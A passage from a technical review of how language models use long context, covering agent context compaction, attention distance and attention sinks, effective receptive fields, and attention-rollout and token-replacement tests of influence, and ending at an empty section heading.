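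For tasks with long documents, the team stored the documents as files, which the agent searched with ordinary text-search commands and read in short excerpts. The baseline model received the whole input at once. The main models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which was its maker's newest. The table gives scores in percent for nine of the 13 benchmarks, with the full history or input first and the 16,000-token limit second. In the first four the history builds up as the agent works, and in the other five the input itself is long.

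| Benchmark | Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real software bugs | 70.0 → 68.8 | 84.4 → 84.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete command-line jobs | 47.2 → 48.3 | 87.6 → 85.4 |
| FRAMES | Combine facts from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles | 81.0 → 79.6 | 90.2 → 87.1 |
| τ²-bench | Serve a simulated customer under set rules | 79.3 → 79.3 | 73.9 → 74.5 |
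| LongBench v2 | Answer hard questions on long documents | 68.0 → 67.6 | 70.8 → 72.6 |
| LOONG | Answer questions that depend on several documents | 70.1 → 79.3 | 79.3 → 82.7 |
| AA-LCR | Reason across about 100,000 tokens of documents | 65.0 → 84.0 | 82.0 → 83.0 |
| RULER | Find and track items in synthetic text | 62.5 → 95.7 | 65.5 → 96.4 |
| BABILong | Reason over facts scattered through books | 67.1 → 92.0 | 70.7 → 94.0 |

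Most of the differences in the first four rows are small enough to be noise. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, so one task is worth 1.1 points. On FRAMES, however, accuracy fell for both models at all four limits tested, by 1.3 to 3.7 points. FRAMES is also the test in which an agent has to collect evidence from many places and combine it.

Belcak and colleagues then had the agent start afresh after every action, with only the task and an updated summary. Opus 4.5 scored 70.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, about the same as with its full history, and GPT-5.6 Sol lost 2 points. The longest context in a run was typically only 7,000 to 9,000 tokens.

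Using a smaller context window can make a model much cheaper to serve. Belcak's team ran three open models on rented processors with context windows of 16,000 and 256,000 tokens, and sent them requests with lengths spread evenly up to the window size. Per generated token, the larger window cost 3.6 times as much for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times for Qwen 3 Coder Next, because each new token requires more work and memory when there is more context to attend to. These figures exclude the cost of processing the input.

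Customers may not see the saving, because providers usually charge a fixed price per token at any length. At list prices, the 16,000-token limit cut the cost of running SWE-bench Verified with Opus 4.5 from $420 to $313. It raised the cost with GPT-5.6 Sol from $168 to $203, because that model wrote 5.3 million tokens instead of 3.1 million.

### Which tasks the compaction results leave out

Most of the results on agent histories come from fairly short tasks. Across the five benchmarks with reported lengths, the median full history ranged from 7,000 to 32,000 tokens, though the longest run reached 200,000. On SWE-bench Verified, more than half of the runs with a 48,000-token limit finished without any compaction. The average scores are therefore weak evidence of what happens when a summary replaces 200,000 tokens.

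In the long-document tests, the gains came mostly from searching, with commands that scanned whole files and passed only the matching excerpts to the model. Compaction contributed little because the median number of compactions was zero or one. The searching agents also wrote far more than the baseline models did. On LOONG, Opus 4.5 produced 0.3 million tokens with the full input and 6.7 million as a searching agent with the 16,000-token limit, so part of its 9-point gain may come from extra reasoning. On LongBench v2, it wrote about the same amount both ways, and its accuracy barely changed.

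Limiting the context hurt smaller models more. The team also ran five open models on SWE-bench Verified, and all five lost accuracy at the 16,000-token limit. Four lost between 3.6 and 13.4 points. The fifth, Qwen 3 Coder Next, fell from 53.0 to 3.6 percent, mostly because it wrote so much at each step that it had little room to make progress between summaries. At 32,000 tokens, three of the five scored within a point of their full-history results.

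These experiments support a narrower claim than the paper's title makes. On most of the tasks tested, a strong model does not need all the text in its context at once if it can find the relevant parts when it needs them. Qin and colleagues marked only a tiny share of the text in benchmark inputs as evidence, which fits this result. Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence does not rule out tasks that benefit from a long context.

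Compaction sometimes has to fail. If an agent records a long series of coin tosses and must later report any one of them, a summary of limited size will eventually lose some outcomes. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. It compares compaction to a situation in which one person sees the whole history and sends a single message to another, who must answer a question about the history using only that message. The smallest summary that can answer a given set of questions at a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that would do so. The summary has to cover all the questions because its writer does not know which one will come.

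They also tested the compaction service that Anthropic offers to developers. They put 15,000 items in the context, told the service that the summary would be used only to answer whether a given item was among them, and then asked. The answers were close to random guessing. A control experiment showed that compaction caused the errors by losing information. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for recording which items belong to a set, made far fewer errors at the same size.

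Belcak's team would answer that an agent can keep its full history in a file and search it, as it does with documents. That works for the coin tosses and the 15,000 items, because the question supplies something to search for. It also suits an agent working alone on a task it knows from the start. It is less suited to a long conversation in which a person later refers to something without giving a usable search term. It is also less suited to checking 300 recommendations for contradictions, which means comparing 44,850 pairs, because two recommendations can conflict without sharing any words. Of the 13 benchmarks, LOONG is closest to this task, since its questions typically depend on several complete documents. On LOONG, the searching agents did better than the models that received everything at once.

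## How far back does a model's attention look?

The experiments described so far measure context use by changing the input and comparing the predictions. Researchers can also record a transformer's attention weights while it processes unaltered text and compute the attention distance from them. This takes only one run, but the result is easy to misread.

### The average and the count

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, computed the attention distance of each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads:

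$$\bar{D} = \frac{\sum_x \sum_i \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}(x)\,(i-j)}{\sum_x \sum_i \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}(x)}$$

x runs over the texts, i is the attending position, j is a token it can attend to, and α is the attention weight. The numerator multiplies each weight by the number of tokens it spans, and the denominator adds up the weights.

On 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia, attention reached back furthest on average in the deepest layers, but the first two layers had longer distances than the next three. This may be because many heads in the first two layers spread their weight thinly over all the preceding tokens. Average distance also varied widely among heads in the same layer. The longest, 14.2 tokens, belonged to a head in the middle of the model that concentrated on words in repeated phrases. A head that spread its weight evenly would average about 7 tokens in a 28-token sentence.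 The sentences averaged 27.7 tokens, so these figures describe attention within single sentences. Vig and Belinkov left longer texts to future work.

On long texts, a head's average attention distance can fall where the head puts no weight. Suppose a head puts 95 percent of its weight on nearby tokens, at an average distance of 100, and the other 5 percent on a name 9,000 tokens back. Its attention distance is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 9,000, or 545 tokens, but it attended to nothing at that distance. A head that spread its weight evenly over the last 1,091 tokens would also average 545, but it could not retrieve the name. Small weights on distant tokens also change the average a lot. If the name received 1 percent of the weight instead of 5, the average would fall to 189.

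One alternative is to count the weight that goes to tokens at least k positions back. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LongAttn*, used this to choose training data:

$$S_k = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{n=k+1}^{L} \; \sum_{j=1}^{n-k} \alpha_{nj}$$

The inner sum is the share of token n's attention weight that goes to tokens at least k back. The outer sum averages this share over all L tokens of the text, counting the first k as zero because they have no tokens that far behind them. In the example above, the inner sum is 5 percent for any k between the nearby text and the name, so this measure captures the distant weight that the average obscured.

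Wu's team cut books, program code and scientific papers into pieces of 32,768 tokens, set k to 8,192, and kept the pieces with the highest scores. They then trained Llama 3 further on the selected text. With 5 billion selected tokens, it averaged 85.2 on a set of retrieval tasks at 32,000 tokens, compared with 78.2 for 5 billion random tokens and 81.8 for 20 billion random tokens. The advantage was smaller on LongBench, where 20 billion random tokens did better than 5 billion selected ones. The count is therefore somewhat useful for choosing training texts. The results are weaker evidence about how much of a text the scoring model uses, because the experiment used the count only to rank texts against each other.

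### Attention sinks

Vig and Belinkov excluded the first token of each sentence from their analysis. It received 57 percent of the attention on average, and more than 97 percent in some heads. They called this null attention because other tokens seemed to attend to the first token by default when nothing earlier was relevant.

The usual name is now attention sink, which comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), a study of models that process endless text with a limited memory. If such a model keeps only the most recent tokens, perplexity jumps by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens drop out, and keeping four of them restores it, as Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) recount in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*

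Attention sinks arise because a head's weights must sum to one, even when it has nothing useful to retrieve. Its output is a weighted average of value vectors, so the head adds little if most of the weight goes to a token whose value vector is small. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined a head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the marker at the start of the text. The marker had the smallest value vector and the apostrophe the largest, so the head adds almost nothing unless the previous token is an apostrophe. In a typical prompt for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the marker received almost 80 percent of all attention.

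The sink depends little on what the text contains. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) measured the share of heads that gave the first token more than 30 percent of their weight on average in 64-token inputs. In Llama 3 8B, that share was 99 percent on natural text and 91 percent on random tokens. No sinks formed in models of up to a billion parameters that the team trained with attention weights that need not sum to one.

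An attention sink distorts both measures of distance. Suppose the heads at position 10,000 put 57 percent of their weight on the first token and the rest on text averaging 20 tokens back. The attention distance is 0.57 × 9,999 + 0.43 × 20, or about 5,700. At position 100,000, the same pattern gives a distance of about 57,000. The share of weight more than k = 8,192 tokens back is 57 percent at both positions. Without the sink, the distance is 20 and the share is zero.

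Even a curve of attention weight against distance can be misleading. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured the average weight at fixed distances. In Llama 3.2 1B, tokens exactly 100 back received 3.7 times as much weight as tokens 5 back. Their sampling had made that distance coincide with the start of the text, so they dropped the measurement at that distance.

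Sinks may also explain why accounts of attention distance disagree, because a head that gives most of its weight to the first token counts as long-range unless the measurement excludes that token. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in models with full attention, most heads in most layers attend to distant context. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026), summarizing earlier work on ordinary transformers, instead reports that lower layers attend locally, distance tends to grow with depth, and only a few heads attend far back.

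The second paper's own design avoids the problem because each head either reads one earlier position with a matching key or finds no match, so the distances need no averaging over weights. In its largest model, with inputs of 16,384 tokens, most heads still read mostly from short distances, and the later layers had more long-range heads.

Removing sinks takes more than dropping the first token, because other tokens can act as sinks too. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) examines all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B and excludes the start marker, the first 64 positions, line breaks, and any token that took more than 5 percent of the attention in its 2,048-token window. Together, these tokens held 60 percent of the attention.

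Wu's team tried to avoid sinks by using only the first layer, where they expected sinks to be weaker, and by penalizing texts whose attention weights were very uneven. Oskin's figures suggest that using the first layer only partly avoids them, since sinks held between 35 and 39 percent of that layer's weight in Mistral-7B, compared with 84 percent two layers later. Oskin defines sinks broadly and measured a different model, but sinks may still make up a substantial part of what Wu's count treats as long-range attention.

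### The choice of denominator

Rizwan and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of 96 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 768 to measure how the sink changes with input length. As the strings got longer, the share of attention on the first token fell by more than half, but the ratio of that share to 1/L, the share each of L tokens would get from an even split, more than tripled.

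The 1/L baseline is too low, however, because the measured share is an average over all positions, and a token near the start has few tokens to divide its weight among. An even split gives the first token 1/2 of the weight at position 2, 1/3 at position 3, and so on. The last column of the table is the measured share divided by the average of these fractions.

| Input length (tokens) | Share on the first token | Relative to 1/L | Relative to an even split at every position |
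|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 31.6% | 30 times | 7 times |
| 192 | 23.9% | 46 times | 9 times |
| 384 | 18.3% | 70 times | 13 times |
| 768 | 12.6% | 97 times | 16 times |

As the context grows, the sink shrinks as a share of all attention but grows relative to an even split, by a factor that depends on how one defines the split. The share is useful for working out how much weight is left for the rest of the text, which was 68 percent at 96 tokens and 87 percent at 768. The ratio measures how strongly the heads favour the first token over an ordinary one. The models had only about a million parameters and a vocabulary of 70 symbols, and three training runs of the same design gave sink shares of 9, 41 and 46 percent at 96 tokens. The sizes of these effects may therefore not carry over to large models, though the arithmetic does.

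Gu and colleagues found that their count of heads with sinks also tends to fall as inputs get longer, and they recommend comparing models only at a fixed length.

The same problem affects the count of weight beyond k positions, which can rise just because the input is longer. A head that spread its weight evenly over everything before it would score 40 percent at Wu's settings. With the same k and an input of a million tokens, it would score 95 percent, because far more of the text would lie beyond the cut-off.

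### Does attention show use?

There is a reasonable case for treating attention as a sign of use. Barbero and colleagues note that attention is the only operation in an ordinary transformer that moves information from one token's position to another. *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) ranked heads by attention distance in diffusion models, which start from masked text and fill it in over several steps. The ranking was nearly the same from one sample to the next, with an average correlation of 0.94. The quarter of heads with the longest distances mattered more for using distant context than the quarter with the shortest.

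Oskin's census shows that weight at the same distance can be worth very different amounts. The texts were novels, and the percentages below leave out the sinks:

- 52 percent of the remaining weight went to the current token and the 64 before it.
- 18 percent went to content words and other meaningful tokens at least 65 back.
- 17 percent went to function tokens at least 65 back, such as commas, articles and line breaks.

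The rest went to places such as sentence openings and earlier occurrences of the current word. Since sinks received 60 percent of the total weight, distant content received only about 7 percent of it.

To find out which attention helped prediction, Oskin turned the heads' behaviour into simple rules. One rule found the earlier occurrence of the current word that a group of heads attended to, and predicted whatever followed it. For example, after "said the", the heads attended to a "the" hundreds of tokens back that was followed by "sergeant". Oskin added each rule to a basic forecaster built on word counts and measured how much more often the forecaster then matched the model's top prediction.

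Using the 16 heads that were best at this raised agreement by about 1.6 percentage points, while always copying from the latest occurrence raised it by 0.6 to 0.7. A rule built on the 16 heads that gave the most weight to distant function tokens added about 0.1, less than rules that used no attention. Attention distance would treat a comma and the earlier "the" as equal if both were 500 tokens back. This also matters for LongAttn, because the heads in Mistral-7B that gave the most weight to distant function tokens were in the first layer, which is the layer Wu's team scored.

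Oskin did not disable any of the 16 heads, so the match with the model's predictions does not prove that the heads caused those predictions. But a model can use distant text successfully while giving it little attention. When a model correctly retrieved a code planted far back in a 128,000-token text, the distant tokens received 6.7 percent of the attention on average, and 23.5 percent in the layer where their share peaked.

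Dangal and Shakya tested more directly whether average attention determines what a model gets from its context. They used small open models and texts of up to 512 tokens. First they measured the average attention weight at each distance from 5 to 95 tokens. It fell steeply until about 40 or 50 tokens back and then levelled off. Part of that fall occurs because the weights must sum to one however many tokens there are.

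Dangal and Shakya then replaced all the prepositions in the last d tokens with line breaks and measured how much the probability of a chosen word dropped. In Meta's OPT-1.3B, the drop grew from 0.064 at d = 5 to 0.095 at d = 60, then stayed about the same. In GPT-2, it was close to 0.028 at every d. They interpret the growing drop in OPT as a sign that the model depends more on prepositions at longer distances. But a larger d also means more replaced words, so we would expect roughly the same pattern if attention fell with distance. The effects also differed by up to a factor of two between repeated runs.

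A later experiment directly increased attention to function tokens by adding a constant to their scores before softmax, in all layers and heads. At the strongest setting, average attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24 percent. If average attention limited the models' use of context, this should have helped. GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B showed no significant improvement. Llama 3.2 3B got worse, though this result comes from only two repetitions. OPT-1.3B gained up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and lost up to 1.5 at longer ones, for a net effect near zero.

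The team concluded that average attention is "largely descriptive rather than prescriptive", meaning that it summarizes where the weight goes, but raising it does not reliably improve the model's behavior. The experiment supports this for a uniform increase in attention to function tokens. It does not show whether more weight on the right token in the right head would help, and the team confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens.

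Their last test gave each model four short facts about people with invented names, separated by filler, and checked whether it ranked the right name above the other three. Random guessing would be right about 25 percent of the time. The table shows the results next to the attention measurements.

| Model | Fall in attention from 5 to 80 tokens back | Right name ranked first, fact 10 tokens back | Right name ranked first, fact 80 tokens back |
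|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90% | 35.5% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 82% | 36.0% | 84.0% |

The gap between Llama and OPT is consistent with the attention measurements, though Dangal and Shakya present it as running against them. OPT's attention fell the least and it retrieved the most names, as one would expect if attention mattered. Better evidence against treating attention as a measure of use is that Llama and OPT each did much better on facts 80 tokens back than on facts 10 back, where average attention was several times higher. This comparison is still imperfect, because moving the fact also changed its spacing from the other three.

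Changing a model's design can also greatly alter its attention without changing how well it predicts text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) compares 7-billion-parameter models trained with and without a gate on each head, a multiplier computed from the current text that lets a head output almost nothing without needing a sink. The gate reduced the share of heads with a sink from 46 to 6.4 percent, and perplexity stayed at 10.1. If sinks aren't filtered out, the two models' measured attention distances could differ greatly even though the models predict equally well.

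The attention weights of a head in the upper layers can also understate its use of a distant passage, because the nearby tokens it attends to may already carry that passage's content.

Attention distance is therefore reasonable evidence that one head or layer attends further back than another, provided the model and input length are the same and the sinks have been removed. It can also help researchers choose which heads to disable in a further experiment. It does not measure reach, because the average can be much shorter than the distance to the furthest token that matters, or amount used, because it does not count tokens. An attention distance of 545 in a million-token input does not mean that the model uses 545 tokens, or that it ignores everything further back. Reporting the window that holds 95 percent of the attention avoids the problem with averages, but a single sink at the start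 of the text can stretch that window to the whole input.

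## How far back does influence reach through the whole model?

Attention weights describe one layer at a time, but the output depends on all the layers together, and information can travel further back through several layers than through any one of them. Researchers describe this distance with two terms borrowed from image recognition. The theoretical receptive field is the farthest distance from which information could reach the output, given the model's design. The effective receptive field is the stretch of input that accounts for most of the measured influence on the output. It measures how far back that influence extends, not how much of the input the model uses.

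### What the design allows

If each layer of a model lets a position attend only to the last W tokens, then after the first layer the vector at that position can hold information from up to W tokens back. The second layer can read vectors up to W tokens back, which already hold information from up to W tokens before them. Each layer adds another W, so a model with L layers has a theoretical receptive field of about W × L tokens. With 12 layers and a window of 512, that is 6,144 tokens. If every layer has full attention, the theoretical field is the whole input, so it doesn't measure how much of the input the model uses.

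A model may not learn to use all of its theoretical field, because information from the far end has to make several hops, one per layer. Hutchins, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *Block-Recurrent Transformers*, trained two 12-layer models with 512-token windows and a theoretical field of 6,144 tokens. One learned from segments of 4,096 tokens, so training could adjust every hop within a segment. The other learned from 512 tokens at a time and read the previous 512 from a stored copy that training could not adjust. On books, mathematics papers and program code, the first model was better by 0.02 bits per token, or about 1.4 percent in perplexity. This small difference can't come from the theoretical field, which was the same for both models.

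Quadrupling the second model's window to 2,048 tokens lowered its perplexity by about 9 percent on the mathematics papers and 3 percent on the books. Hutchins and colleagues suspect that technical text needs direct lookup because of its citations and defined terms, while novels gain more from indirect connections.

MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* gives a mathematical reason for the gap. It puts the effective field of stacked windows at roughly W tokens, however many layers there are. This is partly because of the residual connection, which adds what attention gathered at each layer to the vector already at that position instead of replacing it. Suppose attention supplies 30 percent of the result at each layer and the old vector supplies 70 percent. Information from a token at the far end of the theoretical field must pass through attention at all 12 layers,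 so the token contributes at most 0.3^12, or about one part in two million. Each layer also divides its attention among the tokens in its window, which reduces the contribution further.

### Adding up gradients

The concept of an effective receptive field comes from work on convolutional networks, which process an image through layers of small filters. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) found that influence falls off from the centre of the field roughly like a bell curve, and that the effective field is only a fraction of the theoretical one.

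Points near the centre of the theoretical field tend to have more influence because they have more routes to the output. In a stack of ten layers whose filters each read three neighbouring points, the theoretical field is 21 points wide, and 59,049 routes lead from those points to the output. The central point has 8,953 of them and each end point has one. If all routes count equally, the middle 11 points hold 97 percent of the influence.

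Chi, Rudnicky and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Transformer Length Extrapolation via The Lens of Receptive Field Analysis*, adapted the measurement to language models:

1. Run the model on a text and take its prediction of the next token.
2. Compute the gradient of that prediction with respect to each input token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token at the bottom of the model. The gradient gives the rate at which the prediction changes when those numbers change slightly, and its length serves as the token's influence.
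3. Divide each token's influence by the total, so that the shares sum to one.
4. Add up the shares from the most recent token backwards until the sum exceeds 0.99. The number of tokens included is the effective receptive field.

In symbols, with g_m for the gradient at token m:

$$s_m = \frac{\lVert g_m \rVert}{\sum_n \lVert g_n \rVert}, \qquad c_m = \sum_{n \ge m} s_n$$

If the shares of five tokens, starting with the most recent, are 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.045 and 0.005, the running totals are 0.60, 0.85, 0.95, 0.995 and 1. The effective field is four tokens. With a threshold of 0.9, it would be three.

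Chi and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on 512-token sequences, then gave them inputs of up to 8,192 tokens, scoring the same 1,000 tokens at every length. The models in the table differed only in the window of each layer and were tested on scientific papers. The effective fields come from predictions of the 2,048th token.

| Window | Theoretical field | Effective field | Perplexity, 512 tokens | Perplexity, 8,192 tokens |
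|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 480 | under 512 | 8.27 | 8.27 |
| 80 | 960 | under 512 | 7.28 | 7.29 |
| 100 | 1,200 | under 512 | 7.04 | 7.02 |
| 120 | 1,440 | 768 | 6.77 | 8.90 |
| 160 | 1,920 | 1,024 | 6.41 | 67.5 |
| 320 | 3,840 | 1,536 | 6.04 | 202 |

As inputs grew longer, perplexity stayed flat when the effective field fit inside the 512-token training sequences and rose when it did not. Chi and colleagues concluded that a model handles longer inputs if its training sequences cover its effective field. To check this, they retrained the 160-token-window model on 1,024-token sequences, and its perplexity then stayed at 6.2 out to 8,192 tokens.

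A model with a short receptive field can appear to handle long inputs well. In the table, the model with the 40-token window has the steadiest perplexity because it ignores nearly everything in the longer input, but with 512 tokens it predicts worse than every other model. A flat perplexity curve therefore shows only that the extra text did not make predictions worse.

This matters for ALiBi, a method of representing position that subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to distance. Each head has its own penalty rate. A rate of 0.01 per token divides the weight of a token 100 back by about 2.7, relative to the current token, and that of a token 1,000 back by about 22,000. ALiBi had a reputation for letting models run on inputs much longer than their training sequences.

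In Chi's test, the perplexity of a standard ALiBi model rose from 5.57 at 512 tokens to 5.95 at 8,192. That is far better than 202, but the extra tokens still made the model's predictions worse. When the team made the penalties eight times as steep, the effective field shrank to 768 tokens and perplexity stayed at 7.15 from 1,024 tokens onward, so ALiBi behaved much like a fixed window.

The 0.99 threshold worked less well for the other ALiBi variants. They all needed the full 2,048 tokens to cross it, so their true receptive fields could be longer than the input. The measurement was the same for variants whose perplexity stayed below 7 and those whose perplexity reached 96.

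The gradients did reveal a fault in an older method, which marks each position by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the token's embedding. When models using this method predicted the 2,048th token, influence jumped at the last position that had occurred in training. The jump was at the 512th token after training on 512-token sequences, and at the 128th after training on 128-token sequences.

### Models without attention weights

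A state-space model reads text one token at a time into a fixed-size state, much like an LSTM, so its theoretical receptive field is unlimited. This is sometimes useful. When Hutchins and colleagues added a recurrent state to a transformer, the state carried a book's title and author across more than 60,000 tokens. *DeciMamba* (Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of that field Mamba, a widely used state-space model, uses in practice.

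Mamba has no explicit attention, but algebra can rewrite each layer's output as a weighted sum of its inputs. The weight of token j at position i is

$$w_{ij} = C_i \; e^{A(\Delta_{j+1} + \Delta_{j+2} + \dots + \Delta_i)} \; \bar{B}_j$$

Here B̄ writes token j into the state, C reads the state out at position i, and the exponential shrinks the state with each token in between. A is a negative constant, and each Δ measures how strongly the layer registers the token at that position. Ben-Kish and colleagues took the absolute values of these weights at the last position, scaled them to sum to one, and used them to compute the average distance. This is attention distance applied to implicit weights, and it has the same weaknesses as a measure of reach. They preferred it to gradients because it works on single layers and does not depend on the choice of loss, task and label.

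In this formula, old text fades because the sum of the Δs grows with every later token, which shrinks the exponential. If A is −1 and every Δ is 0.001, 14 percent of the first token's contribution remains after 2,000 tokens and about a ten-millionth after 16,000. A decay rate that suits the training length can therefore erase the beginning of a longer text.

The team trained 80-million-parameter models on Wikipedia text with several sequence lengths. As they lengthened the test input, the average distance kept growing, but much more slowly than the input, so it fell steeply as a share of the input. They also trained a 130-million-parameter model to find a five-digit code hidden in 2,000 tokens of text. It found the code every time at 8,000 tokens and 80 percent of the time at 16,000, but never at 32,000. In one of the layers with the longest reach, the implicit weights linked the end of a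 2,000-token input to its beginning, but at 16,000 tokens those links had almost vanished.

The remedy was to discard the tokens with the smallest Δ partway up the model, so that the upper layers handled about as many tokens as in training. With this change, the model found the code at 128,000 tokens. In a separate test, dropping tokens at random gave better perplexity on long inputs than processing the whole text. Random dropping adds no information, so this supports the idea that the accumulated decay was hurting performance.

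The remedy was weaker when the added text resembled the evidence. When choosing from 100 documents, a model trained to pick the matching document out of 11 was right 37 percent of the time with the remedy and 5.7 percent without it. With 160 documents, the figures were 5.3 and 0.3 percent.

### Relay through the tokens in between

Measuring one layer of a transformer can also understate reach because nearby tokens may already carry information from distant text. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference*, note that attention concentrates on a sink and a narrow band of recent tokens, yet the models do well on long inputs. Drawing on earlier studies, they explain that tokens in the middle of a text absorb the content of relevant text before them, so by the upper layers a token's vector holds a compressed version of distant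 text along with its own meaning.

Suppose a captain's name appears 9,000 tokens back, and a sentence 4,000 tokens back mentions "the captain". In layer 5, the word "captain" attends to the name, 5,000 tokens earlier, and copies information from it. In layer 20, the current position attends to "captain". Information about the name has reached the output from 9,000 tokens away, though no head attended back more than 5,000 tokens.

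Gao and colleagues used this idea to save computation. From the middle layer upward, their system hides a growing part of the old text, until the top layer can attend only to the first few tokens and the most recent 70 percent. It also stops updating the oldest tokens in the upper layers. Combined with a method that reuses the choice of important tokens from one step to the next, the system stayed close to the accuracy of the unmodified models and remained effective on inputs of more than 128,000 tokens. This result fits the relay explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the top layers may not have needed the oldest 30 percent in any form.

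### Influence at the start and the end

Attention rollout is a standard calculation of how much each earlier token contributes to a position, including through intermediate tokens. For each layer, it records what share of a position's new vector comes from each earlier position. If a position gets 20 percent of its vector from a middle token in the upper layer, and that token got 50 percent of its vector from the first token in the lower layer, the first token contributes 10 percent of the position's vector by this route. Rollout sums the contributions from all such routes through all the layers.

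In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) compared rollout with measured gradients in ten open models of 3 to 176 billion parameters. They computed the gradient of the probability of each model's top choice for the next token with respect to every input embedding, then averaged the gradient lengths at each position over 1,000 texts of 256 tokens. The profiles were broad and often U-shaped, with more influence from the earliest and latest tokens than from the middle. With 2,048 tokens of Wikipedia text, both peaks remained, though their prominence varied between models.

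They trace the shape to opposing effects in the architecture. A position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so over many layers influence drifts to the first token. Residual connections work against this by keeping what a position already holds, which favours recent tokens, as do position methods such as ALiBi.

Rollout matched the measured influence profiles only when it weighted attention and the residual connection by their actual shares at each layer. The team defined the error as how far influence would have to move, as a fraction of the text, to turn the predicted profile into the measured one. Over 30 combinations of model and text collection, rollout from attention alone put nearly all the influence on the first token and had an error of 0.62. Giving attention and the residual connection equal shares at every layer gave an error of 0.60, and using the shares measured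 at each layer reduced it to 0.09. For the ALiBi models, this last calculation ignored the words in the text, so most of the profile seems to come from the architecture.

The team also tested the theory by multiplying the output of attention by 0.8 or 1.2 in every layer of six models. The theory predicts that weaker attention shifts influence towards recent tokens and stronger attention shifts it towards early ones. All 24 changes were in the predicted direction, though four were within the noise and most were smaller than predicted. In a 7-billion-parameter BLOOM model, weakening attention raised the share of influence on the last 26 tokens by 2.3 percentage points, compared with a predicted 8.4.

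A U-shaped profile can make the effective receptive field misleadingly long. If the first five tokens of a text hold 2 percent of the influence, a running total from the most recent token cannot pass 0.99 until it reaches them, so the field spans nearly the whole input even if the middle contributes almost nothing. Attention sinks distort attention distance in much the same way.

### Testing scores by replacing tokens

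Gradients and rollout measure influence indirectly. The direct test is to change a token and see whether the answer changes. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) used this test to evaluate scores computed from attention. Most of their prompts were synthetic lookups, such as a list of entries like "river: M" followed by a question about one of them. The rest were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. In each prompt they picked 12 tokens, replaced each with another of the same kind, and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer changed. They then used rank correlation to compare each score's ordering of the 12 tokens with the ordering from the replacements, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse.

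They compared four main scores with the replacements:

- Token distance ranks the tokens closest to the answer highest.
- Attention rollout uses equal shares for attention and the residual connection.
- Attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from a token to the answer.
- Their own score, RIFT, uses only the best single route. Each link's resistance is one divided by its weight, and the best route is the one with the lowest total resistance.

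The table gives results from their first round of experiments, which used 192 prompts for each of two Qwen3 models. The base model comes first and the instruction-tuned version second.

| Score | Correlation with closeness to the answer | Correlation with effect of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Token distance | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.13, 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | −0.73, −0.60 | 0.02, 0.28 |
| Attention flow | −1.00, −1.00 | −0.13, 0.00 |
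| RIFT | 0.19, 0.09 | 0.59, 0.62 |

Attention flow depended almost entirely on position. In a second round, it ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 Qwen3 prompts, whatever the tokens were. The effects of replacement barely depended on position, because the relevant entry could be anywhere in the prompt.

Counting routes also explains this result, but the outcome is the opposite of that in the image networks. With full attention, a route can stay where it is or move forward at each layer, so early tokens have far more ways to reach the end. In a 28-layer model, the token just before the answer position has 28 routes to it, while a token 100 positions back has about 3 × 10^27. Scores that add up all the routes therefore favour early tokens, even if each route carries almost no influence.

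In the later rounds, which covered 576 prompts and included Llama 3.2, RIFT's average correlation with the replacements was between 0.52 and 0.68, depending on the set of prompts. None of the three rival scores exceeded 0.37. Two different replacements for the same token agreed only at 0.59 to 0.71, so RIFT was fairly close to the highest correlation that such noisy labels allow. Jin and colleagues designed RIFT after seeing the first round but fixed the criteria for success before running the later ones.

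Their results don't contradict rollout's success in the position-bias study. Jin and colleagues tested whether the standard equal-share rollout could identify which tokens mattered in a single prompt. Herasimchyk's team used measured shares for each layer and predicted each position's average influence over many texts, where the effects of particular words largely cancel out.

In 94 to 100 percent of prompts, RIFT's best route from the token holding the answer was a single jump to the end of the prompt. In the two smaller Qwen3 models, the jump was usually at layer 20 of 28 on the synthetic tasks. These single jumps suggest that simple lookups over short distances do not depend on relay, though the team did not disable layer 20 to check. The prompts had at most 307 tokens and the models at most 4 billion parameters, so relay could still matter over thousands of tokens.

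### Where gradients mislead

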